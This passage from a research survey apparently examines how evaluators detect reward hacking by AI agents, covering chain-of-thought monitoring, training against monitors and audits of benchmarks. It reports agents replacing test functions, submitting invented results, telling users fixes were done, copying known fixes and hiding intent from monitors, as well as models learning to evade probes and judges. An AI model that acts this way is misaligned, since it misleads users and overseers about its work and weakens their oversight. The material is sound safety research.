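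Letting the judge reason before it answers may be a simpler improvement. *AgentProcessBench* reports that a Gemini judge with reasoning stayed fairly stable on the longest quarter of runs, while the version without reasoning got much worse.

Another option is to train a model on long runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. It located mistakes better than much larger judges and, unlike them, did not tend to flag too many runs or too few. Scout also did well on BixBench, which it was not trained on. But BixBench runs average only 10 steps, so this result does not show that Scout would work on long runs of an unfamiliar kind.

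## Reading the agent's chain of thought

A record of an agent's actions shows what the agent did, and its chain of thought may also show why. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend monitoring the chain of thought, although they expect some misbehaviour to go unnoticed.

### Telling a shortcut from a mistake

The same action can be a shortcut or an honest mistake. Suppose an agent has to speed up a program and deletes a check for invalid input. The deletion is a shortcut if the agent reasoned that the tests never use invalid input, but a mistake if it wrongly believed that another function already did the check. The commands and the final code could be identical in both cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, but readers often cannot make that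 distinction from a log of commands.

In Gui's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's search of the disk could have been ordinary engineering, but its reasoning showed that it was looking for the official fix.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. They had GPT-5 read different parts of agents' records and predict some property of the agents' behaviour, such as whether they had cheated. GPT-5 did much better with only the reasoning than with only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Reading everything generally worked best.

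They score a monitor by multiplying its sensitivity by the share of clean runs that it correctly clears:

score = s × (1 − f)

A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0. Unlike F1, this score does not depend on how common cheating is. But monitors that make different kinds of errors can get the same score. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and no false alarms scores 0.8, and so does one that catches all cheating but flags 20% of clean runs. If 5% of runs contained cheating, the first would report a rate of 4% and the second 24%. Guan and colleagues say their monitors often raised very few false alarms, in which case the score mostly reflects sensitivity.

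Some evaluations use impossible coding tasks, like those in *ImpossibleBench*. In one run, the agent considered a trick with the system clock and called it "arguably cheating". In another, the agent hacked the tests without mentioning anything improper in its reasoning, then told the user it had implemented the fix.

### Hacks with no stated reason

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) estimated how often agents hack without giving a reason. Thirteen models processed data, analysed logs, optimised programs and reconstructed damaged datasets. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts, such as a metadata file with the answers. Automatic rules labelled each run by checking its commands and file access and recomputing its results. Because the rules did not rely on the reasoning text, they could identify hacks that the agent never mentioned.

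The rate of hacking ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A monitor that relies on such a rationale would miss the other 28%. If the true rate of hacking were 10%, it would detect a rate of at most 7.2%, assuming no false alarms.

A monitor that also reads the agent's actions could catch some of the silent hacks, since the rules found all of them that way, so the 28% is not a lower limit on what every monitor misses. A monitor could also miss some of the other 72%, because an agent can give a rationale for a hack without admitting that it is cheating. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file with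 invented accuracy figures. Its reasoning described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. A monitor looking for an admission of cheating could easily miss that, just as a judge in *ImpossibleBench* accepted the "backward compatibility" excuse.

The 72% is also uncertain. Thaman does not report how many episodes it covers. If there were 40, the true share could plausibly be between 56% and 85%. The rules may also have missed some hacks. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the rules had cleared and found no hacks, but with a sample that small, hacks could still be present in up to about 6% of cleared runs. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average, so they could have missed nearly as many hacks as they found.

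Thaman varied task length by linking up to seven steps into a chain in which each step needs the results of earlier ones. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step of every task family, the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. If so, the jump comes from the design of the tasks rather than their length. Each model also attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five hacked chains.

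A comparison of standard and harder tasks is more convincing, because the available shortcuts stayed the same. The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. All thirteen models hacked more often on the harder tasks, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rising from 13.9% to 22.3%. Thaman does not say whether the share of silent hacks also rose, which an evaluator would need to know to correct a rate measured on long runs.

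### Measuring how early the reward is secured

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for detecting hacks that the reasoning text conceals. It is unrelated to the Patronus AI benchmark of the same name. The method assumes that a hack usually takes less effort than an honest solution. The length of the reasoning does not measure this effort, since a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. TRACE therefore cuts the reasoning at successive points, forces the model to answer immediately, and checks whether that answer would earn the reward.

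One of their examples is a problem about how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. The answer, 24, also appears in the prompt, disguised as the problem number. In its reasoning, the model reaches a count of −20, calls it clearly incorrect and then "re-evaluates" it to 24. The model could already answer 24 when the researchers cut the reasoning short, even though the full reasoning looks like self-correction.

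To illustrate the scoring, suppose we cut an honest run and a hacked run at the same five points and sample five answers at each. The table gives invented values for the share of answers that earn the reward.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Hacked run | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is the area under the line that joins the points. Between each pair of neighbouring cuts, this area is a quarter of the average of the two values:

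honest run: 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.275

hacked run: 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975

Both runs eventually earn the reward, but the hacked run had nearly secured it before any reasoning. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), assuming that the model had not yet learned to hack. If that average were 0.4, the method would flag only the hacked run.

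The method also works on hacks that barely change the reasoning. In one experiment, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to solve each problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. Its reasoning looked almost the same as in an honest run, but when it was forced to answer early, its answers were already negative.

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models to exploit planted loopholes, then compared their method with LLM monitors that read the full reasoning. They report F1 gains of over 65% against a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics and over 30% against a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding. For one 3-billion-parameter model, their method reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, the method scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The coding prompt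 included a solution, with instructions not to cheat and to disclose any cheating. The model used the solution anyway and wrote a plausible justification, which the monitor accepted.

An honest model can also get the reward early if the problem is easy or the answer is easy to guess. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks such as multiple-choice questions. In a mixed set of tasks, the method could raise false alarms on the easiest ones. It could also miss hacks if the original model was already cheating, because the threshold would be too high.

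Applying the method to coding agents would be harder. Wang and colleagues tested single answers to self-contained problems, but an agent's progress is saved in files as well as in its reasoning. An evaluator would have to restore the files as they were at each cut and restart the model from partial reasoning, which companies rarely allow outsiders to do. If these obstacles can be overcome, the method might suit long tasks well, because a reward secured in the first few minutes stands out more when an honest solution takes more work.

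The score is safer as a check after training than as part of the reward. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores would teach models to delay the hack until the end of their reasoning. Baker and colleagues found a similar effect when training penalised models for stating their intent to hack, and the models learned to hide it.

### Why more reasoning can make hacks easier to find

Guan and colleagues ran models at several levels of reasoning effort and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. This is better evidence than a comparison of short and long tasks, because the tasks stayed the same. They also found that a small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger model that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. In preliminary tests, asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning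 behind the replies substantially improved detection in many settings.

Some hacks may be too complicated for a model to work out without writing. Dhoot's replication found that eleven models readily followed simple hints but had to write out their reasoning when using a hint required computation. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained to hack. When they replaced a hint of 12 with a sum such as 3×3+3, the model had to write down the calculation, and their largest monitor caught the hack. The same monitor often missed hacks that used the plain number.

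In March 2026, OpenAI published tests of how well models follow instructions about the content of their own reasoning. Larger models did somewhat better, but performance fell quickly as models spent more computation on thinking. OpenAI infers that models might also have trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor.

More recent results from AISI are less reassuring overall. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Concealment still seems harder in long reasoning, though. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep this up over tens of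 thousands of words. AISI had told the models to leave the content out, so the result does not show how often they would do so unprompted.

These findings concern the amount of reasoning, not the length of a run. An agent can take hundreds of steps and write very little before each one. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 copied the answers from a metadata file in two tool calls, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. A hack like that needs hardly any reasoning, however long the rest of the run is. To conceal it, the agent only has to omit one thought and perhaps avoid referring to it later, which is much easier than controlling tens of thousands of words.

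A stated intention also helps only if the monitor detects it, and judges may miss a sentence of reasoning in a long transcript just as they missed harmful actions in the padded ones. Longer reasoning probably helps detection most for hacks that an agent has to plan over many steps, and least for copied fixes.

### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

The advantage of long reasoning depends on models needing to write in order to solve hard problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, could solve harder problems without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and lower values indicate better pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average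 as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between the two. Correlation alone cannot show that lower perplexity is the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. But if the relationship holds, a developer cannot easily avoid the problem, because lower perplexity is one of the main things that pretraining aims for.

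The evidence on post-training (all training after the initial stage) is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the leading models of late 2025, and in OpenAI's March tests, more post-training was associated with less control over reasoning. But the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase that control. These results are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of training. The studies also used different measures. Guan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict an agent's behaviour, while the November study measured unwritten reasoning and control over what a model writes, both of which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could hide a hack might still describe it openly. OpenAI still concludes that chains of thought will become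 harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

Developers may be able to counteract part of this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward does not come from a monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to fool one. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not. It is less clear whether the training could offset the effect of much better pretraining, because a model that can work out a hack without writing has less need for the reasoning that this training tries to make informative.

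The lifecycle study implies that a monitor's sensitivity can fall from one generation of models to the next. Newer models also take on the longest tasks, so comparing cheating rates between old models on short tasks and new models on long ones would mix the effect of task length with the effect of newer models being better at reasoning without writing it down. Separating the two effects requires running the same model on both short and long tasks.

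## Training against a monitor

Using a monitor in training can also change its sensitivity. To teach the model not to cheat, the developer has the monitor read each run during reinforcement learning and reduces the reward for any run it flags. Because the penalty depends on the flag, the model can avoid it either by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

### When honest work pays better

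The coding task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) has simple enough rewards to compare the two. Wong, Engels and Nanda gave a small model programming problems and awarded 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. The model could cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests.

Let p be the chance that an honest attempt passes and P the penalty for a flagged answer. As before, s is the monitor's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. If all code compiles and cheating always passes, the average rewards are

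honest work: 0.5 + 3p − f·P

cheating: 0.5 + 3 − s·P

Honest work pays better when

(s − f)·P > 3·(1 − p)

The gap between s and f therefore determines how strongly a penalty discourages cheating. An evaluator needs the same gap to correct a measured rate. The right-hand side is the reward a model gives up by working honestly, and it is larger on harder problems.

The table assumes that honest attempts pass 35% of the time and that the monitor has a 10% false-positive rate.

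| Penalty | Honest work | Cheating that the monitor flags 90% of the time | Cheating that the monitor never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 2.15 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 0.95 | −1.90 | 3.50 |

With a penalty of 1.5, the model earns more by cheating openly than by working honestly, even after penalties. A penalty of 3 reverses this. The middle row matches the values Wong and colleagues give for a monitor that is right 90% of the time. No penalty affects the last column, and a larger one only makes honest work less attractive, because the monitor also flags some honest answers.

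Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so it does not automatically find the behaviour with the highest reward. GRPO, the algorithm in these small-model experiments, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If undetected cheating never appears in the samples, the model cannot learn it this way. If it does appear by chance, it is reinforced more strongly on hard problems, where fewer honest answers earn a high reward. For example, if a group of 16 answers includes one undetected cheat and each of the 15 honest attempts has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that the cheat is the only answer with a high reward.

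### Penalising the written reasoning

Research on this problem began with *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a reasoning model as an agent in coding environments. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought was far better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only its actions and outputs, so they tried adding the chain-of-thought monitor's verdict to the reward.

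Training against the monitor helped under light pressure. When the pressure was stronger, the agent kept hacking at a significant rate, but the reasoning the monitor read no longer revealed its intention to hack. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking. OpenAI did not release the environments, so outside researchers had to build their own to study the effect.

Google later produced a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking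 became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the hacks at the start and 80 at the end. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack and no others would report a fall of about 10%, although hacking had increased by a quarter and silent hacks had quadrupled. An evaluator who counted hacking-related words would see a fall of 61%.

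Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence is limited because the affected run was small and not part of any production model, and because the solution features measure hacking only indirectly. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of the affected run, so its reasoning remained useful as evidence of hacking, though less so than before.

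Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy may not be enough, because a monitor that reads only the model's output could also lead to obfuscated reasoning, according to work by Drori and colleagues that Wong and colleagues cite. OpenAI also expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve, even without such a penalty.

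Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage improved the monitorability of three models, including one that training against a monitor had degraded. A developer would have to know that a model's reasoning had deteriorated before they could use this remedy.

### Why an accurate monitor can fail in training

A model can also learn to evade a monitor that never reads its chain of thought. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to answer without writing any reasoning first. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a training run as hacked if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers nearly disappeared.

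The experiments used two realistic monitors, an LLM judge (Qwen3 235B) and an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Each monitor had a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of clean answers. With either monitor in a simple penalty scheme, most of the training runs still ended in hacking.

Accuracy alone does not explain this failure. The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate. Random errors leave the model no pattern to learn, whereas a realistic monitor consistently misses certain kinds of answer. If a monitor misses 10% of hacks at random, every hack has a 90% chance of being penalized. With a monitor that always misses the same 10%, the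 model can learn to produce only those hacks.

The judge's errors changed during training. One answer feature associated with missed hacks appeared in 5% of hacks with no monitor and in 29% when the model trained against the judge. Such a feature would have little effect on the results of testing the judge on ordinary examples before training.

Four judges had similar accuracy on examples collected before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began. Models trained against GLM 5.1 as the judge could solve 19.4% of problems after the loophole was gone, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

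The probe failed in two stages. The model first settled on hacks that the probe already misclassified. Later, the model's internal activations also changed, so the probe rated the same answers as less suspicious than it would have with the original model's activations. Nobody had shown the model how the probe worked, but a reward that fell whenever the probe flagged an answer was enough to cause the change.

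### Imperfect monitors that reduced cheating

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong, is more encouraging. It used the same small model and type of coding loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack on 0.09% of problems. It usually discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps without intervention it hacked on about 79% of test problems.

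Penalties based on perfect labels reduced hacking to about zero, and imperfect monitors also helped. A monitor with random errors on 10% of answers reduced hacking to an average of 15%, with one of three training runs hacked. An activation probe that was only 80% accurate during training did better, with no hacking after training in any run.

The probe's success does not necessarily contradict the later failures. The benchmark's probe learned from hacked and clean answers to the same kind of problem, while the simple probe in the later study learned from relevant datasets from outside the task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own coding environment, it suppressed hacking too, but the model's activations still shifted away from it in new training runs, by about as much as with the simple probe. The shift disappeared only when the researchers repeated the runs that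 had supplied the probe's examples, and a company training a large model could rarely afford to do every run twice.

The benchmark also used few runs, so it could have missed a failure. If a training method led to hacking in 63% of runs, three runs would still show none about 5% of the time. The training may have been too short as well. By the calculation above, a monitor with 70% accuracy and a penalty of 3 should give cheating a higher expected reward than honest work when honest attempts pass 35% of the time. Yet the benchmark reports that monitors with lowered accuracy could curtail hacking. The penalties may only have delayed the discovery of the loophole, and a delay of another hundred steps would have been enough to make the monitors appear to work.

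The benchmark also tested screening, which removes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This was less effective than a penalty. Even with perfect labels, hacking rose slightly to 0.9%, because screening left in answers that were correct but also contained an attempt to replace the test function. These attempts grew more common and seem to have sustained the hacking. However, an inaccurate monitor did less damage to the model's coding ability with screening than with a penalty.

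The later study itself provides stronger evidence that monitoring can work, because changes to the training scheme made a large difference. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging and whether the penalty increased with the monitor's score. Monitors that accounted for more of the total reward suppressed hacking better (a correlation of −0.65), but models trained against probes also learned more evasion as the probe's share of the reward grew. With light, infrequent penalties, the model hacked despite the penalties, as in the first row of the table. When penalties rose with the probe's or judge's score and were set to their heaviest level, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave almost no correct answers.

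Using easier problems also reduced hacking. When the model could initially solve about half of the problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% when it could initially solve a fifth. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems apparently did more than delay hacking.

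They then applied these lessons to two tasks outside programming. In one, a model answering medical questions could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The improved probe and the improved judge each reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the incentive. In the other, the model could gain reward by adding invented details to a biography. The simple judge had not reduced this at all, but a more capable judge, combined with a lower threshold and easier problems, suppressed it fully, reducing it by 86 percentage points. The probe reduced it by only 9 points.

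Training against a monitor therefore does not always produce hidden cheating, and a well-designed scheme can eliminate most of the cheating that a poor one would leave. However, the successes involve a single small model and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. The researchers could also check each design against the true rate of hacking, which a developer cannot do when the loophole is unknown.

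### Learning from flagged runs without a penalty

Another approach is to leave the reward alone and control where in the model the hacking is stored. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call their version GRAFT. It works in four steps:

1. Freeze the existing model and add two new sets of parameters, one to keep and one to discard.
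2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on, and have the monitor check each attempt.
3. After an unflagged attempt, update both sets. After a flagged attempt, update only the set to be discarded.
4. When training ends, delete the discard set.

Training also includes some tasks with only the first set switched on, so that the model can still work after the deletion. A flagged attempt keeps its full reward, so avoiding the monitor does not increase the model's reward.

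The main experiment used an arithmetic game in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and a function to test it, and received full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor recognised only the first method.

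Without any intervention, Qwen3-8B learned to write tests that always passed. With a penalty, it stopped completely, but on about 26% of attempts it removed the rule about using each number once. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as expected from the last column of the payoff table. The monitor detected no hacking, and Ward and colleagues point out that a practitioner could wrongly conclude that the model was not hacking.

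With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38% of attempts during training, always in the way the monitor could recognise. After the researchers deleted the discard set of parameters, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deletion alone was not enough. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts.

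It is less obvious why the method also prevents hacks that the monitor misses, since those still earn a reward and update the parameters that remain. The simplest explanation is that a model already earning full reward from one hack gains nothing by finding another. This fits the arithmetic game, where the undetectable hacks never became common, but not some of the smaller experiments, where the model used both detectable and undetectable hacks throughout training and the deletion still removed most of both. Ward and colleagues suggest that the discard set learns something general about hacking, but say their evidence for this is limited.

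Those smaller experiments used six toy tasks and a model with 135 million parameters. They also showed that filtering out flagged attempts instead of penalising them left high rates of undetectable hacking. In one task, the model earned extra reward for using any of four emphatic words, and the monitor detected only three of them. Penalising flagged attempts trained the model to use the fourth word consistently.

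GRAFT has had only one test on agent work. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate transcripts from *Terminal Wrench*, half of which contained hacking, with labels on only a fifth of the hacked ones. They then told the model to hack 99 new command-line tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts hacked roughly 30% of them. Without that instruction, most methods had hacking rates below about 5%, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They trained only one model per method, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

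GRAFT has not yet been tested under the conditions that matter most for large coding agents. The reinforcement-learning experiments used models of up to eight billion parameters, single answers, and simple rule-based monitors rather than LLM judges. The researchers also chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, so the 26% figure does not indicate how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT can also fail, for example when the model produces only hacks during training and so has no honest work to learn from, or when the discard set does not capture the hacks that the monitor misses.

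### What a trained-against detector can measure

A detector used in training is no longer an independent measure of the model. Its sensitivity depends on which kinds of cheating the model uses, and training shifts that mix toward the kinds the detector misses.

In the arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B hacked on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning, and 2.0% of attempts used the hack that the monitor could recognise, so the monitor's sensitivity was about 43%. After training with a penalty, the model hacked on about 26% of attempts and the monitor's sensitivity was zero. An evaluator who used the original sensitivity to correct the new measured rate would divide zero by 43% and still estimate a hacking rate of zero.

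Real monitors show less extreme changes. In the biography task, the probe that Wong and colleagues trained caught 68% of the invented material in its own training data, but only about 30% of what appeared as hacking became common. Ignoring false alarms, an evaluator who assumed 68% detection would correct a measured rate of 15% to about 22%, when the true rate at 30% detection would be about 50%.

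Switching to another LLM judge may not solve the problem. In three of the coding runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. These figures have wide intervals, and stronger judges or better prompts might do better. But if judges share weaknesses, training against one can make a model harder for all of them to assess. Agreement between two judges would then be even weaker evidence that little cheating remains than it is for a model that wasn't trained against a judge.

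A fall in the measured hacking rate also looks the same whether the model has stopped hacking or learned to evade the monitor. In the LessWrong benchmark, probe penalties reduced real hacking to zero. In the arithmetic game, a penalty reduced detected hacking to zero, but 26% of attempts still involved hacking. Only a separate test of each answer, which never influenced the reward, allowed the researchers to distinguish the two outcomes.

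For coding agents, held-out tests and logs of planted exploits could serve this purpose, as long as the developer has kept them out of training. They fail for different reasons than a judge does, so an agent that has learned to evade the judge is less likely to evade them too.

GRAFT gives the model no incentive to avoid flags, so the monitor's measure of hacking should stay more accurate during training. But the monitor's flags also determine which hacks go into the discard set. Any hacking that survives the deletion is likely to be of a kind the monitor missed, so the final model still needs a separate check.

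An outside evaluator may not know which monitors a developer used during training. If one was a judge with instructions similar to those of the evaluator's judge, the evaluator's judge could have lower sensitivity on that model than on older ones. The newer model would then appear to cheat less even if it cheated just as often. The developer could prevent this mistake by disclosing which detectors influenced training and which it reserved for evaluation.

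### Longer trajectories

None of these experiments varies trajectory length. The coding model in *Steering RL Training* wrote single answers of at most 1,536 tokens, and the reinforcement-learning experiments on GRAFT also used single answers. Ward and colleagues trained command-line agents that could take up to 64 turns, but did not report how short runs compared with long ones. The finding that easier problems reduce hacking is about difficulty, not length.

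The payoff calculation gives some reason to expect training against a monitor to work less well on long tasks. If the penalty equals the reward for passing, honest work has the higher expected reward only when s − f is greater than the chance that an honest attempt fails. Suppose honest attempts pass 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. The gap between s and f must then exceed 20 percentage points on the short tasks and 80 on the long ones. But the gap seems to shrink as runs get longer. The judges that Rahman and colleagues tested on ordinary mistakes all had their largest gap on the benchmark with the shortest runs.

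Long runs could also make evasion harder to learn. An agent that cheats repeatedly may have to avoid detection at every step, and a single flag on a run of several hundred steps gives little information about which step caused it. Because GRPO gives the whole run one reward, a model would need many more examples to connect the penalty with a particular action. It would also be harder for the model to learn which action was dishonest, so it could learn honest work more slowly too.

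An experiment could separate these effects by training the same model against the same monitor on short and long versions of a task, with the same loophole and a similar chance of honest success. Held-out tests would measure the true rate of hacking in both versions. Comparing the monitor's sensitivity before and after training would then show whether longer runs change how quickly the model learns to evade the monitor.

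## Re-examined evaluations and real coding sessions

In the training experiments, researchers could check every answer for hacking with a separate test. Ordinary evaluations rarely have such a test, and real coding work has none. Without one, the true amount of hacking is unknown, but researchers can search the same runs more closely and see how much more they find.

### From high scores to every run

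An early example is METR's June 2025 report on OpenAI's o3. METR looked for cheating on two sets of tasks, using a different method for each. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating can produce an implausibly high score, so staff read the runs with such scores. On HCAST, a larger set, no score can exceed 1, so the score doesn't distinguish a successful cheat from an honest success. METR therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the outputs and report suspected cheating. Both methods produced many false positives, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

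METR first noticed cheating in three families of RE-Bench tasks because of the high scores. Staff then read every o3 run on those families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score unremarkable. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

METR reports reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and more than 43 times that rate on RE-Bench, or at least 30%. It suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, because the tasks were harder or because the harness was different. Part of the difference may also come from how thoroughly the runs were checked. Reviewers read every run in three RE-Bench families, but on HCAST they read only the runs that another model had flagged. If that model caught half of the cheating, the true HCAST rate would be 1.4% and the ratio would fall to about 22.

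METR also tried both searches on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cases and the LLM monitor found four, with two cases on both lists. A formula ecologists use to estimate totals from such overlaps gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR found. On that estimate, the score search caught half of the cases and the monitor two-thirds. Five cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and the formula leaves out anything that neither search could find, such as a failed attempt that the monitor did not recognise. METR concluded that its counts may be significant underestimates.

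In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, including the chains of thought. OpenAI returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged chains of thought contained reasoning about reward hacking, so the classifier's highest scores were reliable. Ten random cases are too few to estimate how much hacking it missed. Even if all ten were clean, up to 26% of the lower-ranked queries could contain hacking.

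### Audits of public benchmarks

The research group DebugML has described patterns of cheating on agent benchmarks and contributed most of a set of 1,000 labelled Terminal Bench runs on Harbor, a site that hosts agent tasks. The labels separate task-level cheating, in which the agent exploits a loophole in the task, from harness-level cheating, which comes from the program around the model. The set contains 469 runs with harness-level cheating, 373 with task-level cheating and 154 clean runs. It is meant for testing LLM judges, so these proportions do not estimate how often agents cheat.

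The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since tightened their leaderboard rules. They now require a transcript of every passing run and score any run with reward hacking as zero. Because the transcript rule covers only passing runs, it will not show how often agents try a shortcut and fail.

CAISI, the US government centre, used an LLM tool to search transcripts from its past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman report the share of transcripts in which the agent succeeded by cheating:

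| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for specific tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds. People confirmed each successful case, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others. The tool searched for particular kinds of cheating, several of which other evaluators had already reported, so it could have missed unfamiliar tricks. CAISI once discovered such a trick, in which agents found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

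Averaging over models hides large differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks (1%) by disabling checks or writing test-specific code, while the other four models had no such cases. The 4.8% on CVE-Bench depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because there were only 15 and several models exploited the same loopholes. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It instead sent an endless stream of random data, which also took the server offline.

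Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. The same transcripts could yield a cheating rate of 0.3% or one far higher, depending on whether evaluators consider guessing to be cheating and whether they count failures.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

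Cursor's 2026 audit found a much higher rate. Cursor sells a coding tool and develops its own model, Composer, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare coding agents. For the audit, Cursor had an LLM agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The auditing agent was given the problem and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. According to Jain, it judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Claude found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

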